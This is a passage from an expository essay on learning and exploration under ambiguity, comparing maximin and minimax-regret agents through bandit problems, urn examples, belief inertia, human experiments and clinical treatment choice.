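Economists often describe the incentive to explore with the Gittins index. An arm's index is the fixed payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the arm with the option to switch to the payment at any time. This option makes an uncertain arm's index higher than its expected reward. In the example above, when the good case has a probability of 23%, the new arm's expected reward is 0.39 but its index is 0.5. John Gittins proved that, with independent arms and discounted rewards, an agent does best by always pulling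 the arm with the highest index.

*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) extends this theorem to maximin agents. An agent becomes less willing to try an arm as that arm becomes more ambiguous, and more willing to try it as the other arms become more ambiguous. An arm's index under several priors is never higher than the lowest index that any one of them gives. In the example the two are equal, because a lower probability of the good case is always worse for the agent. In other problems the index can be strictly lower, and then no single prior explains the agent's behaviour. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) proves a similar theorem for a broader class of worst-case preferences, but it requires a weaker definition of optimality.

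Ordinary risk, unlike ambiguity, typically encourages exploration, according to Li's dissertation, *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*. Suppose the new arm's chance of paying were either 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.7 or 0.3. A Bayesian agent would then try the arm if it saw more than about a 12% chance that the arm was the good one, because it could keep a very good arm and quickly drop a very bad one. A wider credal set brings no such benefit, because a maximin agent considers only the unfavourable end. Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people try too few new technologies and products.

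Ambiguity about reward noise can also discourage exploration. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) gives a two-period example with a safe project that returns 1 and a new project that returns either 0 or 2, plus noise. The noise may average −0.5 or +0.5. In the last period the agent assumes it averages −0.5, so it picks the new project only if the chance of returning 2 is above 75%, rather than the 50% required if the noise averaged zero.

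In Pourbabaee's full model, the agent keeps investing in the new project as long as the project's probability of a high return stays above a cut-off. The cut-off is higher for agents who are more averse to ambiguity. It also rises if an expert supplies unambiguous information about the project, presumably because the agent then has less need to learn by investing.

### Certainty traps

Maximin is an extreme attitude, but milder ones can have the same effect. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study agents that follow the smooth ambiguity criterion. Such an agent gives each possible model θ a probability μ(θ). If R(a, θ) is the expected reward of action a under model θ, the value of the action is

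φ⁻¹( Σ μ(θ) · φ(R(a, θ)) ).

When φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected reward. When φ flattens out at higher rewards, a high reward under one model makes up less for a low reward under another, and the agent is averse to ambiguity. Battigalli and colleagues use φ(x) = −e^(−λx) in their main example, where a larger λ means more aversion. As λ grows, the value approaches the reward under the worst model the agent thinks possible, as in maximin.

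In the example, an urn holds black, yellow and green balls, and the agent knows that one-third are black. In each round it bets on black or on yellow, wins €1 if it is right, and learns only whether it has won. It considers three equally likely models, in which yellow makes up two-thirds, one-third or none of the balls. A bet on black wins one-third of the time in every model, so the agent learns nothing from it about the share of yellow balls.

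A bet on yellow also wins one-third of the time on average. An ambiguity-neutral agent therefore loses nothing by trying yellow once, and it can gain by staying with yellow after a win. An ambiguity-averse agent values the first yellow bet at about 0.297 if λ is 1 and about 0.106 if λ is 10, both less than black's 0.333. If it is patient enough, it will still try yellow once, planning to keep it only after a win. This requires a discount factor above about 0.35 when λ is 1 and above about 0.87 when λ is 10.

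Now suppose that two-thirds of the balls are yellow. An agent that never tries yellow wins half as often as it could. An agent that tries yellow once has a one-in-three chance of losing, and if it loses and isn't patient enough to try again, it stays with black too. Nothing it sees afterwards conflicts with its beliefs, because it expects black to win one-third of the time and black does. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent's action is best given its beliefs, which correctly predict the results of that action but may be wrong about other actions.

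In *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015) show that the set of self-confirming equilibria expands as ambiguity aversion increases. An agent learns the odds for the action it keeps taking, so only the alternatives remain ambiguous, and a more ambiguity-averse agent finds them less attractive.

Battigalli and colleagues (2019) study how agents come to settle on an action. If only one action is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion doesn't change which actions can be self-confirming, but an averse agent settles at least as early as a neutral agent with the same prior. Whenever the averse agent ends up with the best action, the neutral agent does too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Battigalli and colleagues call the bad outcomes "certainty traps". In one example, a shop knows that 90% of customers will buy at a low price but thinks that either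 80% or none will buy at a high one. If the true figure is 80% and the high price is more profitable, an averse shop is more likely than a neutral one to stay with the low price.

These results can fail when several actions are ambiguous, because a cautious action may also be the most informative one. Battigalli and colleagues describe an agent that cares only about the current round and considers a good and a bad model equally likely.

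| Action | Average reward in the good model | Average reward in the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Bet aggressively | 9 | 1 |
| Bet conservatively | 5 | 4 |
| Don't bet | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A neutral agent bets aggressively. Even in the good model, this bet pays nothing one time in ten, and after one such result the agent stops betting and learns nothing more. A moderately averse agent bets conservatively. Because that bet always pays 5 in the good model and 4 in the bad one, the agent knows the model after one round and can switch to the aggressive bet. A full maximin agent would refuse to bet, since not betting guarantees 4.2, more than either bet guarantees, so only moderate aversion helps here. Battigalli and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

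### Experiments with people

People seem to undervalue exploration. Anderson (2012) used six two-armed bandits to measure how people value an uncertain arm. The subjects stated their Gittins indexes and how much they would pay to learn an arm's true average. Their indexes were significantly lower than optimal, which suggests that they explored too little. But they offered significantly more than the optimal amount to learn the true average, and both results are consistent with ambiguity aversion.

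The experiments in Anderson's 2001 thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, make some explanations other than ambiguity aversion less likely. People explored too little even when exploring carried no separate cost and the arms were equally risky. A disproportionate preference for immediate rewards didn't fit the data well either. However, ambiguity aversion predicts that people's errors should change with small changes in the mean and variance of the arms, and the errors changed only with the number of rounds. Anderson concludes that mental shortcuts are also a likely cause.

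In an older experiment, reported in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, Meyer and Shi (1995) asked people to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical airlines, one with a known chance of leaving on time and one with an unknown chance. People tried the unknown airline too little when it was promising and too much when it was not. A general dislike of ambiguity would explain only the first error.

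Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, found that ambiguity-averse people were more willing to explore. They first measured how often people would pay to swap a lottery with unknown odds for one with 50–50 odds. About a month later, 72 of the same people played a 25-round game in which they decided when to switch permanently to a better technology. Switching in round 8 earned about $20 on average, while never switching earned about $9. The players didn't know the best time to switch, but they could pay $0.50 for each practice game.

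The more ambiguity-averse players bought more practice games, and the more risk-averse players bought fewer. The raw correlations were weak, at 0.21 and −0.17, but both effects were statistically significant in a regression. The extra practice didn't lead to higher earnings.

Practice games paid nothing, so people could buy one without accepting an ambiguous reward. This may explain why the result differs from Anderson's low Gittins indexes and agrees with the high prices that the same people offered for the true average. Battigalli and colleagues make a similar distinction. In a bandit problem, the agent can learn about an ambiguous arm only by pulling it, which an ambiguity-averse agent dislikes doing.

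The value of information to such an agent also depends on its alternatives. Suppose the agent must choose once between two arms, one averaging 0.7 and the other 0.3, and its credal set gives each arm a 30% to 70% probability of being the better one. If it can't randomise, it can guarantee an expected reward of only 0.42. Learning which arm is better would raise this to 0.7, so the information is worth 0.28. It is worth 0.20 to a Bayesian agent that gives each arm a 50% probability of being better. But if one arm is known to average 0.5 and the other averages either 0.7 or 0.3, with the same probabilities as before, learning which is worth 0.06 to the maximin agent and 0.10 to the Bayesian.

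Partial information can be worth even less. In another example from Battigalli and colleagues, an ambiguity-averse agent can pay a small fee to see the colour of the ball drawn in the first of two rounds. Its best initial plan is to pay, and to bet on yellow in the second round if it sees yellow. But one yellow ball leaves enough ambiguity that the agent would then prefer to bet on black. The agent doesn't pay because it foresees this change.

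### When ambiguity prolongs learning

Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, consider an agent that can pay to watch a noisy signal before betting on the colour of a ball from one of two bags. One bag is half red and half blue. The other has more of one colour by a known amount, but the agent doesn't know which colour. Moderate ambiguity makes the agent watch for longer, because it needs more evidence before every prior in its credal set supports the same bet. Above a certain level of ambiguity, the evidence would cost too much, and the agent bets on the known bag without watching the signal.

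Georgalos and Hey (2019) tested this with 114 people over 20 rounds in *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*. A correct bet paid £10, and the signal cost 2 or 4 pence a second. People bought some of the signal in 64% of rounds. Georgalos and Hey classed 14 people as extremely ambiguity-averse because they rarely bought any and mostly chose the known bag. But in 14% of the rounds in which people bought some, they then bet on the known bag, which should never happen under the theory.

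Auster and colleagues found that ambiguity can both lengthen and shorten a search. They adapt a problem studied by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which someone pays for evidence until ready to make an irreversible decision. In their example, the head of a biotech company looks for proof that a drug works. Proof can arrive at any time, but only if the drug works. Suppose proof of a working drug takes a month to arrive on average, and a Bayesian gives up when the probability that the drug works falls to 10%. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and finds no proof gives up after 2.2 months. A maximin agent with a credal set from 30% to 70% worries, late in the search, about abandoning a drug that works, so it uses the upper end of its set, which takes 3.0 months to fall to 10%.

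Early in the search, the agent may instead worry that the drug doesn't work and the search is a waste of money. If it foresees that it will later search for too long, it may stop early, at a randomly chosen time, to prevent this. More ambiguity strengthens both tendencies.

Both depend on the worst case changing during the search. The worst case for someone who launches the drug is that it doesn't work, but for someone who has abandoned it, the worst case is that it does. If one state of the world were worse whatever the agent did, the agent would behave exactly like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in its set, as it does in the bandit with a safe arm and one ambiguous arm.

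## When more data removes ambiguity and when it does not

An agent that never tries an ambiguous arm stays ignorant of it. If data arrive whatever the agent does, as when a bettor watches someone else draw balls from an urn, ambiguity often shrinks, but it can also last forever or even grow. Which of these happens depends on what the agent thinks might change between draws and on which priors its credal set contains.

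### Updating a set of priors

In the usual method, after each draw from an urn, the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to each prior it holds over the urn's possible compositions, and the resulting posteriors form its new credal set.

Suppose an urn holds three balls, either one or two of them black, and the agent's priors give the two-black urn a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. A black draw is twice as likely from the two-black urn as from the other, so it doubles the odds of that urn under every prior, and a white draw halves them. After 30 draws with replacement, 20 of them black, the odds have risen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The probability of the two-black urn now ranges from 99.1% to 99.99%, and the range for the chance that the next ball is black has narrowed from 0.37–0.63 to 0.664–0.667.

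The economist Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that repeated draws from the same urn remove ambiguity in this way. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) restates his condition, which is that every prior gives the true composition a positive probability. All the posteriors then concentrate on that composition. The paper's own theorems also require the set of priors to be compact, which here means that every prior must give each composition at least some fixed minimum probability, such as the 10% in the example.

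Ambiguity can also disappear when the agent is wrong. Suppose the true share of black balls is 3/5, but the agent considers only 1/3 and 2/3. Marinacci and Massari show that all the posteriors converge on 2/3, which fits the draws better but is still false. If the true share is 1/2, the draws never permanently favor either composition. Whenever the agent has drawn equal numbers of black and white balls, the posteriors equal the priors, and the set again runs from 10% to 90%. Simple urns rarely produce an exact tie between models, but real data such as stock returns may support several models about equally well.

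### Three urns

*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) describes three situations that differ in how much an agent can learn. Every urn in these situations holds five balls. One of them, the "coin ball", is black or white depending on a fair coin toss that the agent doesn't see.

| | Risky urn | Fixed ambiguous urn | Changing urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other four balls | Two black, two white | At least one of each colour, the rest unknown | As in the fixed urn, but a new person chooses them before every draw |
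| Lowest chance of black at the start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lowest chance of black after one black draw | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| Chance of black in the long run, if the coin ball is black | 0.6 | The observed share of black draws | Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 |

In the third situation, the coin ball has the same colour in every urn. The people who choose the other balls know nothing about earlier urns or draws.

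The fixed and changing urns look the same to the agent before any draws, but differ after one black draw. With the fixed urn, a single composition must explain both the first draw and the next. With the changing urns, the agent can fear that the first urn had three other black balls and that the next has only one other black ball. The first draw would then reveal little about the coin ball. Under these assumptions, the coin ball is black with probability 4/7, and the chance of another black draw is (4/7)(2/5) + (3/7)(1/5), or 0.314.

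Suppose that after many draws the agent is certain that the coin ball is black. The risky urn then has three black balls out of five, so the next ball is black with probability 3/5. Each changing urn has the black coin ball and one to three other black balls, so the probability is between 2/5 and 4/5. More draws never narrow this range, because past draws give no information about what the next person will put in. A maximin agent would value a $100 bet on black at $40 and one on white at $20, compared with $60 and $40 for the risky urn. The fixed urn loses its ambiguity, as in Marinacci's result.

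### What the agent tries to learn

Epstein and Schneider model this with a set of parameters, a set of priors over them and a set of likelihoods. A parameter is a fixed feature that the agent hopes to learn. A likelihood gives the probability of each observation for each value of the parameter. For the fixed urn, the parameter is the share of black balls, and the agent has many priors but only one likelihood. For the changing urns, the parameter is the colour of the coin ball. The agent has a single 50–50 prior over it and many likelihoods, one for each belief about the other four balls, and any of them may apply to any draw. The agent predicts the next draw by combining every posterior it still holds with every likelihood. Learning narrows the posteriors but does not change the likelihoods.

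Even the coin ball's color is hard to identify. If 60% of the draws are black, the coin ball may be black, with half of the others black on average, or it may be white, with three of the others black every time. Both explanations make black draws 60% likely, so an agent that kept every explanation would never decide between them.

Epstein and Schneider therefore add a test. A theory consists of a prior and a likelihood for each past draw. The agent keeps a theory only if the observed draws are at least α times as probable under it as under the best theory, where 0 < α ≤ 1. Under the best theory, chosen with hindsight, the other balls were mostly black whenever a black ball was drawn and mostly white whenever a white one was. If the coin ball is black, each black draw then had probability 4/5 and each white draw 3/5. If it is white, the probabilities are 3/5 and 4/5. After 100 draws, 60 of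 them black, the draws are only (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, as probable under the best theory with a white coin ball as under the best theory with a black one. Unless α is tiny, the agent concludes that the coin ball is black.

The same model produces a simple formula for an investor who learns about the average return on US shares. After t months, the investor's estimates extend on each side of the observed average by

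λ + bσ/√t,

where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, b depends on α, and λ measures influences on returns that the investor doesn't expect ever to understand. With one of Epstein and Schneider's settings, this comes to about 18 percentage points a year after five years of data and 7.5 after 35 years, and it never falls below 1.2. The second term shrinks like the half-width in LCB. The first behaves like the fixed distance in a robust Markov decision process.

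### When an observation widens the set

Data can also create ambiguity. With the changing urns, the agent starts by giving the coin ball exactly a 50% chance of being black. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with α = 0.1 gives a range of about 40% to 80%, because it can explain the draws in several ways.

Dilation is a stranger effect, in which the set widens whatever the agent observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example from the philosopher Roger White. Someone who knows whether a statement X is true writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then paints over the heads and tails markings. The coin lands with "X" facing up, and the question is whether it landed heads.

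Before the toss, the probability of heads was 50%. The coin landed with "X" showing. "X" is on the heads side if X is true and on the tails side if X is false, so the probability of heads is now the probability of X. If the agent's credal set gives X a probability anywhere from 30% to 70%, heads now has the same range. The range would have been the same if "not X" had come up. Suppose the agent owns a bet that pays $100 on heads. Under maximin, the bet is worth $50 before the agent looks and $30 afterwards, whichever side it sees. The agent would refuse to sell the bet for $45 before looking but would agree afterwards. Infra-Bayesian agents use a different update that avoids such reversals.

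The encyclopedia's defense of dilation in a single agent is a comparison with a group of people who agree that the coin is fair but disagree about X. When they see "X", they start to disagree about heads as well, and each of them is reasoning correctly. Dilation still looks like a defect, since an ordinary Bayesian never expects to lose by seeing free information. But Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist and refuses ever to dilate has to give up nontrivial ranges of probability.

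More tosses of a fair coin with "X" written on one side wouldn't help an agent learn whether X is true, because "X" comes up half the time either way. The agent needs evidence about X itself.

### Stubborn priors

Ambiguity about a single, unchanging urn can also last forever if the credal set includes priors arbitrarily close to zero. In the three-ball example, the probability of the two-black urn might start anywhere from 0 to 100%. After the same 30 draws, a prior of 90% rises to 99.99%, but a prior of 0.01% reaches only about 9%. Lower priors end up lower still, so the set still covers everything from 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Peter Walley accepted it as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance.

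Leaving out the extreme probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Take a coin with an unknown chance of heads. A Beta prior has two positive parameters, a and b, and its expected chance of heads is a/(a + b). After n flips with y heads, this becomes

(a + y) / (a + b + n).

The sum a + b therefore acts like a count of imaginary earlier flips, and the larger it is, the less each new flip changes the agent's estimate. Suppose the credal set contains priors whose expected chance of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent then sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips.

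| a + b | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.496 to 0.504 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.104 to 0.896 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Each of these priors would converge on the truth after enough flips. But because a + b has no limit, some priors will have hardly moved however many flips the agent has seen. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder proves that every value inside the initial range stays in the set after any sequence of flips.

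Vallinder criticizes the view, which he attributes to the philosopher James M. Joyce, that a rational agent should include every prior its evidence allows. Joyce accepts inertia about a coin of unknown bias. Vallinder argues that inertia would extend to nearly everything, because almost nothing rules a prior out before any evidence comes in. The agent would then stay maximally uncertain about every statement that its evidence didn't logically settle. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

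One way to avoid inertia is to restrict the set. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of a to b, but this limits only the expected chance of heads. A ratio between 1/9 and 9 gives the set in the last row of the table, which never narrows. The limit has to apply to a + b. Walley's "imprecise Dirichlet model" fixes this sum and lets the expected chance be anything between 0 and 1, so the agent starts with no idea whether the next flip will be heads. With a + b = 2, the range narrows to between 0.499 and 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 flips.

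This remedy fails if observations can be wrong. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, consider a doctor who wants to know what share of a population is ill and sees only the results of an imperfect test. Walley's set contains priors that assign almost all their probability to nearly everyone being ill. If the test were perfect, observing one healthy person would be enough to shift them. But if the test misses 1% of ill people and everyone is ill, the probability of ten negative results in a row is 10⁻²⁰. A prior that gave all other possibilities a combined probability below 10⁻²² would therefore still lead to a probability of about 99% that nearly everyone is ill after those results.

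Piatti and colleagues prove that if both kinds of error are possible, the probability range for the next patient stays at 0 to 1, however many results there are and however small the error rates. With a single ordinary prior, a tiny error rate would make almost no difference. They conclude that an agent needs stronger initial beliefs than Walley's set provides. Since almost any real measurement can be wrong, this seriously limits how ignorant an agent can be at the start and still learn.

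### Rejecting priors that predict badly

Another remedy is to drop the priors that the data contradict. Suppose the agent puts no limit on a + b but applies Epstein and Schneider's test with α = 0.1. The 1,000 flips were less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ times as probable under a very stubborn prior centred on 0.9 as under a stubborn prior centred on 0.5, so the agent rejects the prior centred on 0.9. The remaining priors put the chance of heads between about 0.47 and 0.53. This range narrows in proportion to 1/√n, as a confidence interval does.

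Vallinder considers a simpler test, in which the agent drops any prior that gave the evidence less than some fixed probability. That test could leave the agent with no priors, and its result could depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Epstein and Schneider's test avoids both problems because it compares each theory with the best one and goes back to the original set after every draw, so a rejected theory can return.

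Vallinder also objects that rejecting or restricting priors goes beyond the evidence, which using a set of priors was meant to avoid. This is a fair objection to Joyce's view, but it matters less for an agent that has to act, because such an agent can't learn without some assumption about how quickly to revise its beliefs.

In *Learning under Ambiguity*, Heyen (2014) found a different fault. Rejection can make an ambiguity-averse agent prefer ambiguity. Suppose two urns each hold one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's color in the risky urn, but how it was chosen in the ambiguous urn is unknown. At first, a maximin agent that considers every prior values a $1 bet on black at 50 cents for the risky urn and 33 cents for the ambiguous one.

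Now each urn produces a black ball. For the risky urn, the chance of another black ball rises to 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, the prior that best fits the draw puts probability 1 on the third ball being black, and it gave the draw a probability of 2/3. With α = 4/5, the agent rejects every prior that gave the draw a probability below 4/5 of that, or 8/15. This removes the 50–50 prior, which gave the draw 1/2, and every prior more pessimistic than it. Under the worst remaining prior, the chance of another black ball is 7/12, which is higher than 5/9, so the agent now prefers to bet on the ambiguous urn.

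A value of α below 3/4 would prevent the switch in this example. But Heyen proves that for every α above 0, some pair of urns and some series of draws produce such a switch, although smaller values of α require urns with more unknown balls. He also proposes two changes to the model that avoid the problem.

Other researchers have worried that the model removes too much ambiguity. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) responds to an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues in which people kept violating the sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected utility theory that Ellsberg's urn choices violate. Its agent keeps every prior whose expected log-likelihood is within a margin γ of the best. A larger γ represents a more stubborn agent, which keeps more priors, so more ambiguity remains in the long run even when the urn never changes.

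### How people learn about ambiguous urns

*Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors* (Bland and Rosokha, 2021) tested Epstein and Schneider's model on 84 students. Each urn held four marbles, at least one of each colour. For the "compound" urn, the experimenters picked at random from urns whose contents the students had seen. For the ambiguous urn, they told the students nothing about how they had chosen two of the four marbles. The students chose between sure amounts and bets that paid $33 or $5 before any draws, after three draws and after six.

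Bland and Rosokha estimated that about 60% of the students followed Bayes' rule with a single prior for both urns. Another 25% did so for the compound urn but used multiple priors for the ambiguous one. These estimates assume that each student had Beta priors over the chance of drawing black. When they instead required priors over the three possible urns, they estimated that 58% used multiple priors for both urns and only 22% used a single prior for both.

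The data favoured the Beta version by a factor of about 10⁶⁸. The main estimates hardly changed when Bland and Rosokha limited the Beta priors to chances of black between 1/4 and 3/4, the range in which the true chance had to lie. This suggests that the advantage didn't come from letting students believe in chances outside that range. The Beta version also lets students change their minds quickly, whereas with priors over the three urns a single draw can move the expected chance of black by at most about 13 percentage points.

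Among students who used multiple priors for the ambiguous urn, the average estimate of α was 0.83. That is close to the 0.8 in Heyen's example, so the switch to preferring ambiguity may also occur in realistic settings. Six draws are too few to tell whether any student's ambiguity would eventually have disappeared.

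## Judging an exploring agent by worst-case reward or by worst-case regret

A maximin agent maximizes its worst-case reward. An agent can instead minimize its worst-case regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have gotten. Unlike maximin, this usually gives the agent a reason to explore.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays 1 or 0, and its average is either 0.1 or 0.9. Over 1,000 rounds, the best expected total is 500 if B's average is 0.1 and 900 if it is 0.9.

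| Policy | Total if B averages 0.1 | Total if B averages 0.9 | Guaranteed total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Try B 20 times, then keep the arm that looks better | 492 | about 900 | 492 | about 8 |
| Always play B | 100 | 900 | 100 | 400 |

If B is the worse arm, trying it lowers the agent's reward by 8. If B is the better arm, the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the trial only about once in 140,000 times. Of these three policies, maximin picks the first, because its worst-case reward is 500 and the second's is 492. Minimax regret picks the second, because its largest possible regret is the smallest of the three.

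The agent can reduce its regret further by playing B until failures outnumber successes by three and then switching to A for good. If B averages 0.1, the switch comes after 3.75 pulls on average, for an average regret of 1.5. If B averages 0.9, the agent abandons it with a probability of 1 in 729, for an average regret of about 0.5. The largest regret is therefore 1.5 and the guaranteed total is 498.5, but under maximin a policy that guarantees 500 still ranks higher.

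In symbols, write V(π, m) for the expected total of policy π in model m, and V*(m) for the most that any policy could earn in that model. Maximin picks the policy that maximises

min over m of V(π, m),

while minimax regret picks the policy that minimises

max over m of [V*(m) − V(π, m)].

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, which agree only in special cases. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, gives the main case, in which V*(m) is the same in every model. This explains why the maximin agent did explore when it knew that one arm averaged 0.7 and the other 0.3, but not which was which. The best total was 700 in both models, so maximising the lowest total also minimised the largest regret.

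### Savage's reading of Wald

Abraham Wald's 1950 book on statistical decisions recommended choosing by the worst case when no prior is available. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) recalls that Wald always stated this rule in terms of negative income, which makes it maximin. But in Wald's typical problems the best achievable income is zero in every state of the world, so negative income equals regret. Savage believed the regret version was Wald's own until Wald told him otherwise. Savage called regret "loss" because he thought "regret" sounded emotional and wrongly suggested that people always find out how much they missed.

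One of Savage's examples shows why the difference matters to someone who can pay for information. There are three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player has to guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime, and loses 8 for a wrong guess, but may first pay 1 to look at one coin. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

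The player can't affect the tax or the bonus, so they drop out of the regret. A player who doesn't look can do no better than guess at random, for an expected regret of 4. A player who looks at a randomly chosen coin, and guesses that the odd one is of the other kind, is wrong one time in three. The expected regret is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, so a player following minimax regret would look.

A maximin player would never look. Because of the tax, the worst outcomes all occur when the odd coin is a penny. Guessing "penny" without looking gives −10 in that case and 12 in the other, and looking would reduce the −10 to −11 or less. The tax has no bearing on the guess, but it determines whether the player gathers evidence. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the general complaint that maximin considers only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are.

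Savage had already criticized maximin in a 1951 article. Manski reports that Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" and objected that it can require people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they have.

### Rules that ignore all the data

Savage didn't spell out that objection, but a clinical trial provides a simple case. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, considers an old treatment that cures a known share α of patients and a new one that cures an unknown share β. In a trial, N patients receive the new treatment and n of them recover. A rule δ(n) gives the fraction of later patients who will get the new treatment after n recoveries. Its expected cure rate is

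α + (β − α)·E[δ(n)].

Keeping the old treatment for everyone guarantees an expected cure rate of α. Any rule that switches patients after some trial results could switch them when β is below α, which would make its expected cure rate lower than α. So if β could be anything from 0 to 1, maximin keeps the old treatment whatever the trial shows.

Maximin can reject a rule over a tiny expected loss. Suppose the old treatment's cure rate, α, is 0.5, and a rule switches to the new treatment only if all of 100 trial patients recover. If the new treatment's cure rate, β, is 0.4, the chance of 100 recoveries is 0.4¹⁰⁰, and the rule's expected cure rate is about 10⁻⁴¹ below 0.5. Maximin therefore rejects the rule, although it would raise the cure rate from 50% to nearly 100% if the new treatment almost never failed. This is a worse failure than refusing to pay for a trial, because the data here are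 free and already collected.

LCB would adopt the new treatment after those 100 recoveries because, with the half-width of 0.136 from the S-and-N example, the lower end of the interval is 0.864, which is above 0.5. LCB drops values of β that the data make implausible, whereas maximin in Manski's problem keeps every value that was possible at the start.

Minimax regret counts both kinds of mistake. If the new treatment is better, the regret is (β − α) times the expected fraction of patients who get the old one. If it is worse, the regret is (α − β) times the expected fraction who get the new one. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) favours regret partly because it treats the two error probabilities symmetrically.

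Data from even one trial patient can reduce the largest possible regret. Suppose α is 0.5 and doctors use the new treatment only if that patient recovers, which happens with probability β. For β above 0.5, the regret is (β − 0.5)(1 − β), which peaks at 0.0625 when β = 0.75. For β below 0.5, it is (0.5 − β)β, which has the same maximum at β = 0.25. Without any data, the largest regret is 0.5 if everyone gets the same treatment and 0.25 if patients are split evenly. Following the single result therefore reduces the largest regret to a quarter of that from an even split, and no other rule based on one patient does better. With 100 patients, choosing the treatment with the higher observed cure rate brings the largest regret below 0.01.

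For larger trials, Manski computes the minimax-regret rule numerically and finds it close to this simple comparison of cure rates. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, finds the same in many settings, but the two rules differ significantly for small samples and certain trial designs.

Doctors who follow minimax regret can also end up ignoring all data, though in narrower circumstances. Suppose they measure blood pressure so precisely that no two patients share a value, and assume nothing about how responses at different values are related. The trial then gives them no information about the next patient, and Stoye proved that under minimax regret they would ignore it. Manski points out that a Bayesian with a certain worst-case prior would ignore it too. The doctors could use the data if they assumed some similarity between patients, such as a limit on how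 fast the response changes with blood pressure.

The problem is harder when even unlimited data would not show which treatment is better, for example because the trial patients differ from the patients doctors will treat. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that ignoring all data is again optimal under maximin in a large class of such problems. If the remaining doubt is severe enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and all of them sometimes randomise. To see why randomising helps, suppose the new treatment might be better or worse than the old one by 0.2 and no data can settle which. Choosing either treatment risks a regret of 0.2, while flipping a coin between them gives an expected regret of 0.1.

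Manski found that when data come from people who chose their own treatments, a rule that gives everyone the treatment favoured by the estimate can have a higher largest regret with more data. It was about 0.34 with 25 observations and 0.40 with 100, partly because noise in small samples acts like randomisation, and more data remove it.

### Objections to minimax regret

The best-known objection is that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Suppose an agent can't randomise and must choose between P and Q, which have the following rewards in two models.

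| Option | Reward in model 1 | Reward in model 2 | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 8 | – | 6 |

Without R, the best reward in model 2 is 4, so P falls short by at most 2 and the agent chooses it. Adding R raises the best reward in model 2 to 8. P now falls short by 6 there, so the agent switches to Q, even though it doesn't choose R and the rewards for P and Q haven't changed. A maximin agent chooses Q in both cases.

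The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that such reversals are very widespread under minimax regret. A new option can cause one only if it is strictly best in some model, as R is in model 2. Otherwise, it leaves every benchmark, and so every regret, unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret therefore can't produce the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar one more attractive.

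Manski replies to Chernoff that a reversal is a problem only if it lowers welfare. When minimax regret gives a single answer, the agent never passes up an option that is at least as good in every model and better in some. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier argued that such consistency axioms can't be judged apart from the context of a decision. These arguments are persuasive for a bandit problem, where the actions are fixed and the natural menu is every policy that uses them. They are less persuasive when a designer has to choose which policies to compare, because that choice can change the answer.

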